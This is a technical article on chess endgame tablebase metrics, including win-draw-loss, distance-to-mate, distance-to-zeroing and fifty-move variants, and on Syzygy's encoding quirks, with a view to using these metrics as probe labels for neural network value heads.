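# Win-draw-loss, distance-to-mate and distance-to-zeroing metrics as probe targets for chess value heads

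## Solved endgames, value heads and probes

An endgame tablebase is a database that gives the exact result of every chess position with a small number of pieces. Complete tables exist for up to seven pieces, including kings, and anyone can download them. Researchers can therefore compare a neural network's output, or the numbers inside the network that lead to that output, with the exact answer, whereas in a middlegame the best available check is a stronger program's evaluation. However, tables differ in what they record. Some give the result and others give a distance to a later event, and a position that counts as a win in one table can count as a draw in another.

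### Working back from mate

Chess involves no chance or hidden information, so under a fixed set of rules every position has a game-theoretic value, which is the result (win, draw or loss) when both sides play perfectly. Perfect play here means that a player with a won position keeps the win and a player with a drawn position does not lose. *Compressed Game Solving* (Considine, 2024) traces the idea to Zermelo's theorem of 1913, before which it was not clear that games could be solved in general. Nobody knows the value of the starting position of chess, but when few pieces are left, a computer can calculate a position's value without heuristics. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls this the exact minimax value.

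The method is retrograde analysis. Instead of searching forward from a position, the program starts from the checkmates and works backwards. It counts in plies, a ply being one move by one player. Considine writes the procedure as a recursion on two growing sets: L(n), the positions in which the player to move loses within n plies, and W(n), those in which the player to move can force a win within n plies. For chess it comes to this:

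- L(0) contains the positions in which the player to move is already in checkmate. W(0) is empty.
- W(n+1) contains every position with at least one legal move into L(n).
- L(n+1) contains L(0) and every position that has legal moves, all of them leading into W(n).

The program repeats the last two steps until neither set grows, which must happen because the number of positions is finite. Every remaining position is a draw. Such a position has no move into the lost set and, unless it is stalemate, has at least one move that avoids the won set. That move leads to another remaining position, so each player can keep avoiding defeat forever.

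King and rook against a lone king is a small enough ending to work through in full. Janičić, Marić and Maliković (2018), in *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains*, count 399,112 legal positions, of which 175,168 have White, the side with the rook, to move and 223,944 have Black to move. Rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference in an ending without pawns, so the positions with Black to move can be merged into 28,056 distinct ones. Bain and van Hoff (1994) describe a table with that many entries in *Chess Endgame Database for White King and Rook against Black King (KRK)*.

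In 27 of those entries Black is already in checkmate. Taking back one White move from the mates gives the 1,512 positions on the full board in which White can mate at once. In another 78 entries, every Black move allows such a mate. The rounds continue to alternate in this way until they find no new positions. The number of newly lost entries peaks at 4,553 for a depth of fourteen White moves and drops to 390 at sixteen moves (32 plies), the last depth with any new entries. The remaining 2,796 entries, about a tenth of the table, are draws because Black can either take the rook immediately or is stalemated.

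This calculation gives both the result of a position and its distance to mate. The result depends on whether the position ever enters the won or lost set, and the round in which it enters gives the distance to mate. Even in so simple an ending, a strategy can be perfect by the first measure but not by the second. Janičić and colleagues used computer-assisted proof to show that a short list of instructions (mate if possible, otherwise shrink the space around the Black king, and so on) wins from every position with White to move, but following them can take 33 moves, roughly twice as many as necessary.

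Solving an ending requires first solving the smaller endings that captures can lead to, as well as the endings that promotions can produce. Lichess' *Op1* explains that solving king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn correctly would mean generating 175 eight-piece endings, because a pawn can promote to any of four pieces and a piece other than a queen is occasionally the only good choice.

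The largest complete collection freely available is the seven-piece Syzygy set, which Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man finished in 2018. It covers 423,836,835,667,331 distinct legal positions in 18.4 terabytes, according to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. With eight pieces, the number rises to about 3.8 × 10^16. Lichess now hosts tables for about 1.3% of those, in which at least one pair of opposing pawns block each other, and describes full eight-piece tables as "not on the horizon". *Strongly solved Ostle* reserves the term "strongly solved" for a game in which the value of every legal position is known. Chess with seven or fewer pieces nearly meets that standard, with some exceptions related to the rules.

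### The fifty-move rule and the halfmove clock

The recursion above puts no limit on how long the winning side can take, but tournament chess does. Under Article 9 of FIDE's Laws of Chess, the player whose turn it is can claim a draw if each side has made its last 50 moves (100 plies in total) without a capture or a pawn move, or if the player's intended move would complete that count. The game continues if nobody claims. After 75 such moves by each side (150 plies), the game is drawn automatically, unless the last move is checkmate.

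The game-theoretic value of a chess position depends on the rules in force, and the rules on long endings have changed often. The fifty-move rule goes back to Ruy López's book of 1561. As analysts found endings that needed longer, FIDE added exceptions. In 1989 it allowed 75 moves in six listed endings, including two bishops against a knight, but it later went back to fifty everywhere. Hashemi (2023), in *The Saving 75-move rule*, dates the separate 75-move rule to the Laws of 1 July 2014. Before then, the arbiter could not intervene if neither player claimed a draw, whether from stubbornness or from ignorance of the Laws. Some wins with two bishops need up to 66 moves to capture the knight. Those positions were wins under the Laws of 1989 and are draws under the Laws that FIDE (2022) approved and has applied since January 2023.

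The result of a position can also depend on the halfmove clock, which is the number of plies since the last capture or pawn move. A player cannot see the clock on the board, but the standard text notation for chess positions records it. At the World Rapid Championship in December 2024, Hikaru Nakamura had Alexander Donchenko's king in check and would have mated on his next move. But exactly fifty moves had passed without a capture or a pawn move, putting the clock at 100, so Donchenko claimed a draw and got it. With the clock at 20, the same arrangement of pieces is a loss for Donchenko in two plies.

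Most tables do not take the fifty-move clock as a separate input. The Syzygy tables account for the fifty-move rule, but *Syzygy endgame tablebase probing*, part of the documentation for the widely used python-chess programming library, warns that their win, draw and loss values assume a clock of zero, as it is directly after a capture or a pawn move. A researcher who looks up a position from the middle of a long manoeuvre therefore gets its value with the clock at zero, which may differ from its value with the actual clock.

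The Syzygy tables also leave out positions in which a player may still castle. This matters little, because Lichess estimates that such positions make up under 0.2% of all eight-piece positions. The tables also contain no record of earlier positions, although FIDE lets a player claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time. If the game starts from the position being looked up, this omission is harmless, since a winning side that gets closer to its goal with every move never repeats a position. In a real game, the winning side may already have repeated positions before the lookup, so the next move on the shortest path can bring about a third occurrence and let the defender claim a draw.

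### What a chess network computes

A chess network receives a position as numbers, typically arranged in a stack of 8 × 8 grids, one for each kind of piece of each colour, with further entries for the side to move and castling rights. Networks modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, also receive the halfmove clock and several preceding positions. The clock matters in any comparison with a tablebase, because a network without it cannot distinguish Donchenko's draw from a loss.

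The numbers then pass through many layers. Each layer combines the previous layer's numbers using weights set during training, and the intermediate results are the network's hidden activations. After these layers, the network branches into separate outputs called heads. *Chess AI* describes deep networks as approximating two functions, policy and value, and the usual design has a head for each. The policy head assigns a probability to every legal move. The value head evaluates the position, giving either a single number or three probabilities for win, draw and loss. A playing program normally calls the network many times inside a search and chooses its move from the combined results, whereas the value head's output comes from a single pass without search.

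That number differs in kind from a tablebase entry. *On the Value of Chess Squares* defines the value function as the probability of winning from a given position, and converts between this probability w and an advantage c measured in pawns:

w = 1 / (1 + 10^(−c/4))

An advantage of four pawns thus means odds of ten to one. A solved position, however, has a fixed result under perfect play, so an output of 0.7 can only express uncertainty about that result or an expectation about players who make mistakes. The games that supplied the training results determine which players those are. Evaluating the value head against a tablebase therefore first requires a rule for converting a probability into a win, a draw or a loss. If the tablebase gives a distance, it is not obvious that the value head's output should correspond to it at all.

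### Reading the activations

The value head outputs only one to three numbers, and the layers before it may carry much more information. A probe can test this. It is a small model trained to predict a label y, such as "win" or "40 plies to mate", from the vector of activations h at some layer. To get the data, the researcher runs the network on many positions, stores h for each one, and looks up its label. One of the simplest probes is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum w·h + b with fitted weights w and a constant b. The researcher then scores the probe on positions not used for fitting.

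The probe is deliberately simple because a large, flexible one might compute the answer from whatever board information remains in the activations, and its success would then show little about the network. When a weighted sum succeeds, the network has already done most of the computation needed to make the quantity readable. This doesn't show that the network uses the quantity to choose moves, and a probe can also score well by detecting something cruder, such as which side has more pieces. Experiments need controls for both possibilities.

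Endgame tables suit this work because they supply exact labels in almost unlimited numbers. Machine learning researchers noticed this long before anyone probed a deep network. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Chess (King-Rook vs. King)* (1994) describes such databases as an "oracle" for testing rules that a program has learned from examples. The task was to predict, from the coordinates of the three pieces, how many moves White needs to win. The choice of label was easy because, with no pawns on the board and mate never more than 32 plies away, the fifty-move rule hardly matters.

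With more pieces, the choice of metric matters. The longest forced mate with seven pieces takes 549 moves and begins with a queen and a pawn against a rook, bishop and knight. In ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview*, the endgame researcher Marc Bourzutschky points out that White promotes the pawn to a knight after only six moves and that the complexity lies in the ending that follows. Hashemi notes that a winning capture or exchange can take more than 500 moves to arrange with that material. Just before the promotion, the position is a forced win for White if the fifty-move rule is ignored. Its distance to mate is more than a thousand plies, but its distance to zeroing is one ply because the next move is a pawn move. Under the fifty-move rule, Black can claim a draw on this line hundreds of moves before mate.

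If a network's value head gives White a 95% chance of winning there, that evaluation is excellent according to a table that ignores the fifty-move rule, but badly wrong according to one that applies it if White has no quicker route. From the same activations, a probe for the distance to the next pawn move should return a tiny number, and a probe for the distance to mate an enormous one. The same problem can arise in less extreme positions, since a win that is 200 plies from mate and one ply from a pawn move can also be a draw under the rule. Whether the network evaluates such a position correctly therefore depends on the metric chosen.

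## What each tablebase metric records

All the metrics are calculated by assuming that both players play as well as possible. They differ in which positions count as won, where the ply count stops, and whether the halfmove clock is part of the position. In the formulas below, p is a position and q is any position reachable from p in one legal move. Results are from the viewpoint of the player to move, so a win in q is a loss for the player who just moved.

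### Results: WDL and WDL50

WDL, the plain win-draw-loss value, ignores the fifty-move rule. With +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, the recursion is:

- v(p) = −1 if p is checkmate, and 0 if p is stalemate.
- Otherwise, v(p) = the maximum over q of −v(q).

These equations alone do not determine every value, because positions can repeat. If p led only to q, and q only back to p, the equations would hold whether p was a win and q a loss or both were draws. Retrograde analysis removes the ambiguity by assigning +1 or −1 only where one side can force mate in a finite number of plies. WDL does not record how long a win takes, so a mate in one move and a mate in 549 moves both get +1.

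WDL50 takes the fifty-move rule into account, which requires a second variable. Let n be the number of plies left before a player can claim a draw, or 100 minus the halfmove clock. Then:

- v(p, n) = −1 if p is checkmate, and 0 if p is stalemate or n = 0.
- Otherwise, v(p, n) = the maximum over all moves of −v(q, 100) if the move is a capture or a pawn move, and of −v(q, n−1) if it is not.

Here the recursion always ends, since every quiet move uses up a ply and captures and pawn moves are irreversible. WDL50 compares v(p, 100) with plain WDL. If both are wins, the position is a true win, scored +2. If WDL gives a win but v(p, 100) is a draw, the position is a cursed win, scored +1. Blessed losses and true losses get −1 and −2 in the same way, and positions that are drawn even without the rule get 0. *Chess endgame news* (Haworth, 2019) calls cursed wins "frustrated" wins and blessed losses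 "saved" losses. WDL50 also doesn't record how long a win takes, and it covers only positions with a clock of zero.

### Distance to mate

DTM adds a count of plies to plain WDL:

- DTM(p) = 0 if p is checkmate.
- If p is won, DTM(p) = 1 + the minimum of DTM(q) over the moves that keep the win.
- If p is lost, DTM(p) = 1 + the maximum of DTM(q) over all legal moves.

Distance-to-mate (DTM) is the number of plies until mate when the winner minimises that number and the loser maximises it. Since the winner always makes the last move, DTM is odd when the winner is to move and even when the loser is. DTM doesn't record when captures and pawn moves occur. A line that mates in 150 plies is safe from a draw claim under the fifty-move rule if it includes a pawn move every ten plies, but not if it has no pawn moves or captures before mate.

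### Distance to zeroing

The count for DTZ stops earlier. Haworth describes an attacker who minimises, and a defender who maximises, the wait for a pawn move, a capture or mate, while both protect the theoretical result. As a recursion:

- The cost of a move from p to q is 1 if it is a capture or a pawn move, and 1 + DTZ(q) if it is not. DTZ is 0 at checkmate.
- If p is won, DTZ(p) is the lowest cost among the moves that keep the win.
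- If p is lost, DTZ(p) is the highest cost among all legal moves.

A capture by the losing side also ends the count, although the losing side will not choose it if it can hold out longer. DTZ leaves out everything after the next zeroing move.

Many older tables count the winner's moves instead of plies, so a mate in m moves is 2m − 1 plies away with the winner to move and 2m with the loser to move. Tamplin and Haworth (2004), in *Chess Endgames*, also found that programs handled captures differently. Christoph Wirth's program assumed that the winner makes every capture that ends the count, so its depth was one too great whenever the loser was forced to capture. Ken Thompson's original program let the loser capture voluntarily if the ending that followed had a greater depth.

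Thompson's tables used distance to conversion (DTC). The count stops at mate or when a capture or promotion changes the material, but not at an ordinary pawn move. DTC and DTZ are therefore the same in positions without pawns, as Bourzutschky, Tamplin and Haworth note in *Chess endgames*. With pawns, they can differ greatly. Huntington and Haworth (2015), in *Depth to mate and the 50-move rule*, list a position with White's king on f5 and pawns on d3 and d4, Black's king on h2 and pawn on b5, and Black to move. Its DTZ is 2, its DTC is 8 and its DTM is 248. In general, DTM ≥ DTC ≥ DTZ, which Tamplin and Haworth confirmed on their tables for up to five pieces.

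### Zeroing under the fifty-move rule

DTZ50 counts distance the same way as DTZ but replaces "won" and "lost" with "true win" and "true loss". A zeroing move by the winner qualifies only if it leaves the opponent in a true loss. If the winner needs more than 100 plies to reach such a move, the position is a draw and has no DTZ50 value. DTZ50 is therefore never smaller than DTZ where both exist, and it is sometimes larger because the quickest pawn move may lead to an ending that takes too long.

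Haworth (2014) annotates a position with a white king on f5 and pawn on a7 against a black king on d8 and bishops on c2 and f6, White to move. DTZ is 7, and that line ends with the pawn promoting on White's fourth move. But the line passes through a position from which Black can reach a fifty-move draw. DTZ50 is 19 because White needs twelve more plies to reach a better moment to promote.

The two metrics can differ even when their values are equal. Bourzutschky and colleagues give a queen ending in which both metrics are 13, counted in the winner's moves, yet one of the DTZ-optimal moves loses the win under the fifty-move rule.

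DTZ50 assumes a clock of zero, but it also gives the result for any other clock value c. A true win remains a win exactly when c + DTZ50 ≤ 100, since the winner must reach the next zeroing move or mate within the remaining plies. WDL50 alone is not enough for this test, because it is +2 whether the zeroing move is 3 plies away or 99. Muller (2019), in the chess programming forum thread *DTM50*, applies the same test with distance to conversion.

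DTZ50'' is Ronald de Man's extension of DTZ50, and the Syzygy tables use it. It records the same distances as DTZ50 for true wins and losses, and also records distances for cursed wins and blessed losses, which DTZ50 treats as draws.

### Distance to mate with the clock running

DTM50 measures the distance to mate when the defender will claim a draw at the first opportunity. Write it as M(p, n), with n plies left on the clock:

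- M(p, n) = 0 if p is checkmate. If n = 0 without checkmate, the position is a draw and has no distance.
- A move costs 1 + M(q, 100) if it is a capture or a pawn move, and 1 + M(q, n−1) if it is not.
- A player who is winning with n plies left takes the lowest cost among the moves that keep the win. A player who is losing takes the highest cost among all legal moves.

In *DTM50*, de Man (syzygy on the forum) describes how to calculate mate distances under the 50-move rule, where n is the number of plies left before a draw can be claimed. One ply of retrograde analysis, starting from the mates and from the positions after captures and pawn moves, produces the table for n = 1. Another ply produces n = 2, and so on up to 100. With more plies available, the winner sometimes has a shorter mate, which overwrites the longer one. As n falls, a position's mate distance therefore stays the same or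 rises until the position becomes a draw. Huntington and Haworth found a position with two knights against a pawn that has 25 different mate distances, depending only on n.

DTM50 is never smaller than DTM. In the ending with pawns on d3, d4 and b5, DTM50 is 282 plies with the clock at zero, against a DTM of 248, because the shortest mate would let Black claim a draw. The difference can be much larger when the clock is near its limit. Huntington and Haworth list a position with king and two pawns against king and pawn where DTM is 17 and DTM50, at a clock of 99, is 275.

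What a DTM50 table leaves out depends on how many clock values it stores. A table that holds only M(p, 100) gives the correct mate distance directly after a capture, but it cannot guide the winner to that mate, because after one quiet move the relevant value is M(q, 99). In the exchange with Muller, de Man called such a table useless because it gives players the length of a mate that they cannot carry out. Sven Schüle, another chess programmer, replied that one can treat the clock as part of the position and store more values. That is right in principle, but it requires up to a hundred values for every arrangement of pieces.

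### Depth by the rule

None of these metrics directly measures how strict a move-limit rule White could survive. Haworth introduced one that does in 2000 and revised the algorithm for it in *Depth by The Rule* (2001). Call the stretch of play between two zeroing moves a phase. Depth by the rule (DTR) is the length of the longest phase when the winner tries to keep that longest phase short and the loser tries to stretch it. In plies, a position is a true win at a clock of zero exactly when its DTR is 100 or less. The metrics satisfy

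DTM ≥ DTR ≥ DTZ

because the longest phase cannot exceed the whole game and cannot be shorter than the quickest possible first phase.

Bourzutschky and colleagues give an example in which White, to move, has a king on c1 and knights on c3 and d5, and Black has a king on a3 and a pawn on c5. DTM is 115 and DTZ is 42, so the next zeroing move is well within the fifty-move limit. But DTR is 102, so the position is a draw under the fifty-move rule and would be a win under a fifty-one-move rule.

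The DTR calculation uses two numbers for each position, where r is the longest phase still to come and z is the number of plies to the next zeroing move on that line. Going back one quiet ply turns (r, z) into (max(r, z + 1), z + 1). Haworth first used ordinary DTZ in place of z, but later corrected this and gave a counterexample with a white king on a1 and rooks on a2 and b1 against a black king on d1 and bishop on c1. White can capture the bishop at once, so DTZ is 1 and the faulty formula gives a DTR of 2. The true DTR is 3, because the line that minimizes the longest phase starts with a quiet rook move and mates on the third ply.

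### A queen sacrifice with a better DTZ

One position, with White to move, shows most of these differences. White has a king on a6, a queen on d2 and knights on a1 and h4. Black has a king on c8 and a pawn on h5, which is blocked by the knight on h4. In standard text notation, the position is 2k5/8/K7/7p/7N/8/3Q4/N7.

The obvious move is 1.Kb6, which forces 1...Kb8 and allows 2.Qd8 mate. White can instead play 1.Qd8+, but the black king must take the queen, leaving White with two knights against a pawn. *DTM50* (Schüle and Nordlandia, 2019) discusses a text that calls this move "comical" but optimal by DTZ50. White still wins, with mate on move 85.

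The table gives the distances without signs. Before the move it is White's turn, and after it Black's.

| Metric | Before the move | After 1.Kb6 | After 1.Qd8+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| WDL | win (+1) | loss (−1) | loss (−1) |
| WDL50 | true win (+2) | true loss (−2) | true loss (−2) |
| DTM | 3 | 2 | about 168 |
| DTZ, DTZ50 and DTZ50'' | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| DTC | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| DTR | 3 | 2 | at most 100 |
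| DTM50, clock at zero | 3 | 2 | about 168 |

Mate on White's 85th move comes on ply 169, which leaves 168 plies after the queen move. The quoted text gives only one figure for this mate and does not specify whether the fifty-move rule applies, so either the DTM or the DTM50 entry could be somewhat off.

The DTZ row follows from the recursion. After 1.Kb6, mate is two plies away, so the move gives a DTZ of 1 + 2 = 3. After 1.Qd8+, Black's forced capture comes on the next ply, so the move gives 1 + 1 = 2. The minimum is 2, so the sacrifice is optimal under DTZ. The formula doesn't count the loss of the queen or the 84 further moves. Neither WDL value distinguishes the two moves, because both win.

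According to the quoted text, the chess engine Houdini 4 played 1.Qd8+ when it used Syzygy tables. Engines such as Stockfish search for a win themselves and follow DTZ only when they cannot find one, according to python-chess. De Man defends the behaviour as the easiest way to turn the current position into one that is already solved, even if that one is more complicated. Following DTZ is a sound way to guarantee the win, but DTZ is a very poor measure here of how close White is to winning the game.

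The queen sacrifice is the right move only when the clock is at 98. At 97 or lower, 1.Kb6 mates in time and DTM50 is 3. At 98, Black can answer 1.Kb6 by claiming a draw with the intended king move, so White has to give up the queen to reset the clock, and DTM50 rises to about 169. Schüle puts the change at 98 or more, but at 99 the sacrifice is too late because it brings the clock to 100, and Black claims the draw instead of capturing. The DTZ50 test gives the same limit of 98, since 98 + 2 = 100.

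### How Syzygy encodes its numbers

The Syzygy tables consist of two sets of files, one for WDL50 and one for DTZ50'', and a program needs both to look up a distance. According to python-chess, the returned numbers correspond as follows:

| WDL50 | Result for the player to move | DTZ50'' returned |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | true win | 1 to 100 |
| +1 | cursed win | above 100 |
| 0 | draw | 0 |
| −1 | blessed loss | below −100 |
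| −2 | true loss | −100 to −1 |

These ranges let a program read the result from the distance alone, but they distort some distances. In a cursed win, the next pawn move can be one ply away, and the excessive delay may come only in a later phase. Returning 1 would make the position look like a true win, so Syzygy adds 100. A returned value of 130 can therefore mean that the next zeroing move is either 130 or 30 plies away. Syzygy needs to add 100 only for distances up to 100, so the ambiguity affects returned values from 101 to 200 and the corresponding negative values.

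Two consecutive positions in Huntington and Haworth's list show the effect. White has a king on d2 and pawns on e3 and e7 against a black king on a2 and queen on b1. White promotes on the next ply, so the real distance is 1. After the promotion, the next zeroing move is 102 plies away, which makes the win cursed. Under the Syzygy convention, the value is 101 before the promotion and −102 after it. These look like adjacent values in an ordinary countdown, although the real distances are 1 and 102. Huntington and Haworth give 1 for the first position in their DTZ50'' column, without the added 100, so values under the same metric name may differ between sources.

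Rounding is a separate problem, because a returned value of n or −n can mean a distance of either n or n + 1 plies. The example in the python-chess documentation appears to be such a case. White has a king, bishop and knight against a bare king, Black is to move, and the function returns −53. There are no pawns, and a capture by Black would leave a draw, so the count can end only with White's mating move. With Black to move, that takes an even number of plies, so the true distance must be 54.

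In most endings, parity cannot reveal the error this way, because either player may make the zeroing move. Syzygy does not round in phases where rounding would change the result. According to the documentation, a player who follows the tables may still lose one ply to rounding, and carelessly wasting another can turn a narrow win into a draw.

Syzygy's assumption that the clock is at zero can also mislead. In the queen-sacrifice position, it gives +2 and a distance of 2 whatever the clock is, even though the position is a draw when the clock is at 99. A program can correct for this by adding the clock to the distance, but near the limit it also has to allow for rounding. Probe labels taken from the raw numbers have all of these faults.

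### Categories, counts and signs

WDL and WDL50 are ordered categories, so their numbers indicate only rank. The step from a draw to a cursed win is not measurably equal to the step from a cursed win to a true win. Under the fifty-move rule, a cursed win and a draw have the same result with best play. The distance metrics are counts, and a draw has no count because there is no winner to minimise the distance. The zero that Syzygy returns for a draw is a code, so it does not belong in an average of distances.

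The sign gives the result and the magnitude gives the distance, which makes the combined number awkward to treat as one scale. A win with a distance of 1 gets +1, a draw gets 0 and a loss with a distance of 1 gets −1, so three different results have adjacent values. A win that barely beats the fifty-move rule gets +100, which is further from the draw value than an immediate mate is. Dropping the sign doesn't help, because it merges wins with losses. The sign is also relative to the player to move, so it flips after every ply, and a network that always evaluates from White's side needs converted values.

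Counting in plies also avoids information loss that can occur when counting in winner's moves. With winner's moves, a position one ply before mate and the position a ply earlier can get the same rounded depth or different ones, depending on the convention. Haworth, in *Chess Endgame News*, lists ply counting as one of the three things Syzygy introduced, along with the five-valued result and the depths for fifty-move draws.

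No family of tables supplies every metric:

| Metric | Kind of variable | No distance for | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| WDL | ordered category, 3 levels | not a distance | Syzygy, after merging cursed with true results |
| WDL50 | ordered category, 5 levels | not a distance | Syzygy |
| DTM | count | draws | Nalimov, Gaviota, Lomonosov |
| DTZ | count | draws | Tamplin and Bourzutschky |
| DTZ50 | count, at most 100 | draws, cursed wins, blessed losses | Tamplin and Bourzutschky; Syzygy for true wins and losses, with rounding |
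| DTZ50'' | signed count with a coded zero | draws | Syzygy |
| DTM50 | one count per clock value | draws at that clock value | Huntington |

The Nalimov tables cover everything up to six pieces. For seven pieces, DTM comes from the Lomonosov tables, which Haworth used through a commercial program in *Chess Endgame Records* (2013). Huntington's DTM50 tables cover five pieces and a few six-piece endings, and they were the first to give depths for every clock value. Haworth still described complete DTR tables as a future challenge.

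The largest free collection stores distance to zeroing (DTZ) rather than distance to mate (DTM) partly because DTZ files are smaller. For endings of up to five pieces, Tamplin and Haworth's compressed DTZ files took up about half the space of their DTM files. For three pawns against a bare king with White to move, the DTZ data took up only 2% of the space of the DTM data. Zeroing distances stay small because they restart at every pawn move, whereas mate distances grow with each added piece and compress less well.

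## How often the fifty-move rule turns wins into draws

With four pieces or fewer, the fifty-move rule never changes a result if the clock starts at zero, because every forced mate takes fewer than 100 plies. The first effects appear with five pieces. Huntington and Haworth list 37 combinations of a five-piece ending and a winning side, and the rule turns some wins into draws in 24 of them. In 19 of those 24, at most 0.14% of the attacker's wins become draws, whichever side is to move. In the other five, one side has two minor pieces (bishops or knights), and the share can be far higher.

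Bourzutschky and colleagues made the same comparison for six-piece endings without pawns. The rule affects 63 of the 135 endings, but it turns 1% or more of either side's wins into draws in only about twenty of them.

### Where the wins disappear

The table shows the endings with the largest losses and a few others for contrast. The attacker's pieces come first, and kings are left out. Each percentage is a share of the positions the attacker would win without the fifty-move rule. "Drawn" positions are cursed wins or blessed losses. "Delayed" positions remain true wins or losses, but their DTZ50 is larger than their DTZ.

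| Ending | Drawn, attacker to move | Drawn, defender to move | Delayed, attacker to move | Delayed, defender to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bishops v two knights | 50.15% | 70.98% | 1.75% | 2.58% |
| Two bishops v queen and knight | 47.75% | 69.89% | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| Two bishops v bishop and knight | 47.03% | 66.89% | 0.32% | 0.45% |
| Two knights v pawn | 26.35% | 46.87% | 42.16% | 30.80% |
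| Rook and knight v two bishops | 26.20% | 66.08% | 0 | 0 |
| Two bishops v knight | 21.05% | 48.20% | 0 | 0 |
| Rook and knight v two knights | 5.18% | 14.78% | 0 | 0 |
| Queen v two bishops | 1.46% | 8.49% | 0 | 0 |
| Three bishops v knight | 0.15% | 6.16% | 11.28% | 26.80% |
| Queen and pawn v queen | 0.02% | 0.08% | 0.03% | 0.10% |

The five-piece figures come from Huntington and Haworth, and the six-piece figures from Bourzutschky and colleagues. The later paper gives 2.78% instead of 2.58% in the first row, but the earlier paper's position counts support 2.58%.

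Two bishops against a knight, where wins can take up to 66 moves, accounts for much of the table because some larger endings lead to it after a capture. With two bishops against two knights, the attacker never needs more than 76 plies to reach the next capture or mate, well within the 100-ply limit. The rule still turns at least half of the wins into draws, because taking one knight often leaves an ending in which the other survives for more than fifty moves. Checking only whether DTZ is at most 100 would mislabel all of these draws as wins.

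Bourzutschky and colleagues give an example in which White has a king on a5, a queen on g2 and a knight on h5, and Black, to move, has a king on d1 and bishops on b8 and f1. Black can take the queen at once but would then need 52 more moves to win the knight, so White could claim a draw first. The winning line is 1...Bc7+ 2.Kb4 Bd6+ 3.Kc3 Be5+ 4.Kb4 Bxg2. The three checks bring a bishop to e5, where it covers all four squares that the knight can reach from h5, and Black mates within 18 moves of the capture.

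Adding a third bishop to two bishops against a knight removes most of the draws but causes many delays. White can usually avoid a bad exchange, but arranging a better one takes time. With only two bishops, there are no delays because the only useful capture decides the game, so White has no later phase to prepare for.

Two knights against a pawn has both problems. Two knights cannot force mate against a bare king, so White needs the pawn to stay on the board and give Black a legal move at the end. Haworth gives a position with White's king on a1 and knights on b6 and e3, and Black's king on c1 and pawn on a5. After 1.Nbc4, the black king has no legal move and the pawn must advance, so DTZ is 2, but the pawn has advanced too early for White to win within the fifty-move rule. White should instead block the pawn with 1.Na4 and manoeuvre for 84 plies before letting it advance, after which mate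 follows in seven plies. The position's DTZ50 is 86.

In most rows, the rule turns a larger percentage of wins into draws when the defender is to move, but the percentages are of very different totals. In two bishops against two knights, it draws 141,874,223 of about 283 million wins with the attacker to move, and 38,562,549 of about 54 million with the defender to move. There are likely more wins with the attacker to move because the attacker often wins by taking an undefended piece, which the defender would have saved if it were their turn. The percentages give every position equal weight, however rarely it occurs in a game.

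The rule also changes the length of the remaining wins. With two bishops against a knight and White to move, the longest mate falls from 155 plies to 131 because the longest wins become draws. With two pawns against one, the longest mate rises from 253 to 281 because the winner must sometimes play a longer line.

### Seven pieces

The extreme seven-piece case has a white king on d2, queen on h1 and knight on h2 against a black king on f4, rook on b7, bishop on b3 and knight on g5, with Black to move. White wins if the fifty-move rule is ignored, but needs 1,034 plies to force a decisive capture. Under the rule, Black can claim a draw after 100 plies, 934 before that capture. According to ChessBase, Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval announced a 517-move win with this material in May 2006, whereas revoof credits the position to the Lomonosov team in 2012. Waits can also be long with pawns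 on the board, up to 656 plies for a winning pawn advance with seven pieces, according to revoof.

It is less clear whether the rule affects a larger share of wins as pieces are added. Bourzutschky and colleagues expected its effects to become rarer. Ten years later, Huntington and Haworth wrote that its impact grows with the number of pieces. They point to the longest phases, which exceed 160 plies with up to five pieces, 480 with up to six and 1,020 with up to seven.

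However, the length of an ending's longest phase is a poor guide to how often the rule turns wins into draws. Rook and knight against two knights has a phase of 485 plies, but the rule turns only about 5% of its wins with the attacker to move into draws. In two bishops against two knights, no phase lasts longer than 76 plies, but the rule turns 50% of such wins into draws. Neither paper gives percentages for seven-piece endings, so the disagreement remains open.

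### True and cursed wins by distance

Haworth (2014) classifies decisive positions by whether the win is true or cursed and whether its distance under the fifty-move rule is above, equal to or below its DTZ. For cursed wins, this distance is DTZ50'' without the 100 that Syzygy adds. Losses are classified the same way from the defender's side.

| Distance under the rule | True win | Cursed win |
|---|---|---|
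| Above DTZ | The attacker takes longer now to avoid an overlong phase later | The attacker needs the same kind of detour, but it takes more than 100 plies |
| Equal to DTZ | The rule has no effect on the current phase; this is the most common case | The current phase or a later one is unavoidably too long |
| Below DTZ | No such positions exist | The defender gives up length in the current phase to secure the draw |

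The cell is empty because DTZ50 cannot be smaller than DTZ, which can be shown by working backwards from the end of the phase. In a true win, the attacker chooses among the moves that keep the true win. These are a subset of the moves that keep the plain win, so the restriction can only leave the shortest distance unchanged or increase it. In a true loss, the defender has no drawing move and picks the longest delay among all legal moves, exactly as under DTZ.

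In a cursed win, a defender who maximises DTZ can lose a game that the fifty-move rule would have drawn. Haworth's example has a white king on d2, rook on g8 and pawn on a7 against a black king on b6 and pawn on a2, with Black to move. To maximise DTZ, Black makes a quiet king move, which delays the next zeroing move until the second ply but loses even under the fifty-move rule. Black should instead promote at once. White then promotes too, but the ending of queen and rook against queen has a DTZ of 106 plies, so Black can claim a draw. Because Black's promotion is a zeroing move, DTZ50'' is 1, while DTZ is 2.

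A cursed win can also have a DTZ of 100 or less if the detour exceeds the limit. Haworth follows a line that starts with a white king on a1 and knights on e6 and h3 against a black king on f3 and pawn on h4. At first DTZ is 108 and DTZ50'' is 120. After 18 plies they are 98 and 102, so the position is still a cursed win even though White could force a zeroing move within 98 plies. Two plies later they are 96 and 100, and the tables classify the position as a true win.

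### A pawn push that gives up the win

The largest difference between DTZ and DTZ50 that Haworth knew of occurs in a position with queen and pawn against queen. White is to move and has a king on b5, a queen on h6 and a pawn on b6. Black has a king on f2 and a queen on d4. In FEN, the piece placement is 8/8/1P5Q/1K6/3q4/8/5k2/8.

White can push the pawn to b7. This keeps a forced mate if the fifty-move rule is ignored, so DTZ is 1. Under the rule, the push turns a win into a draw. White still threatens to promote, but Black can start checking, for instance with the queen on d5, and White can no longer avoid more than 100 plies without a capture or pawn move.

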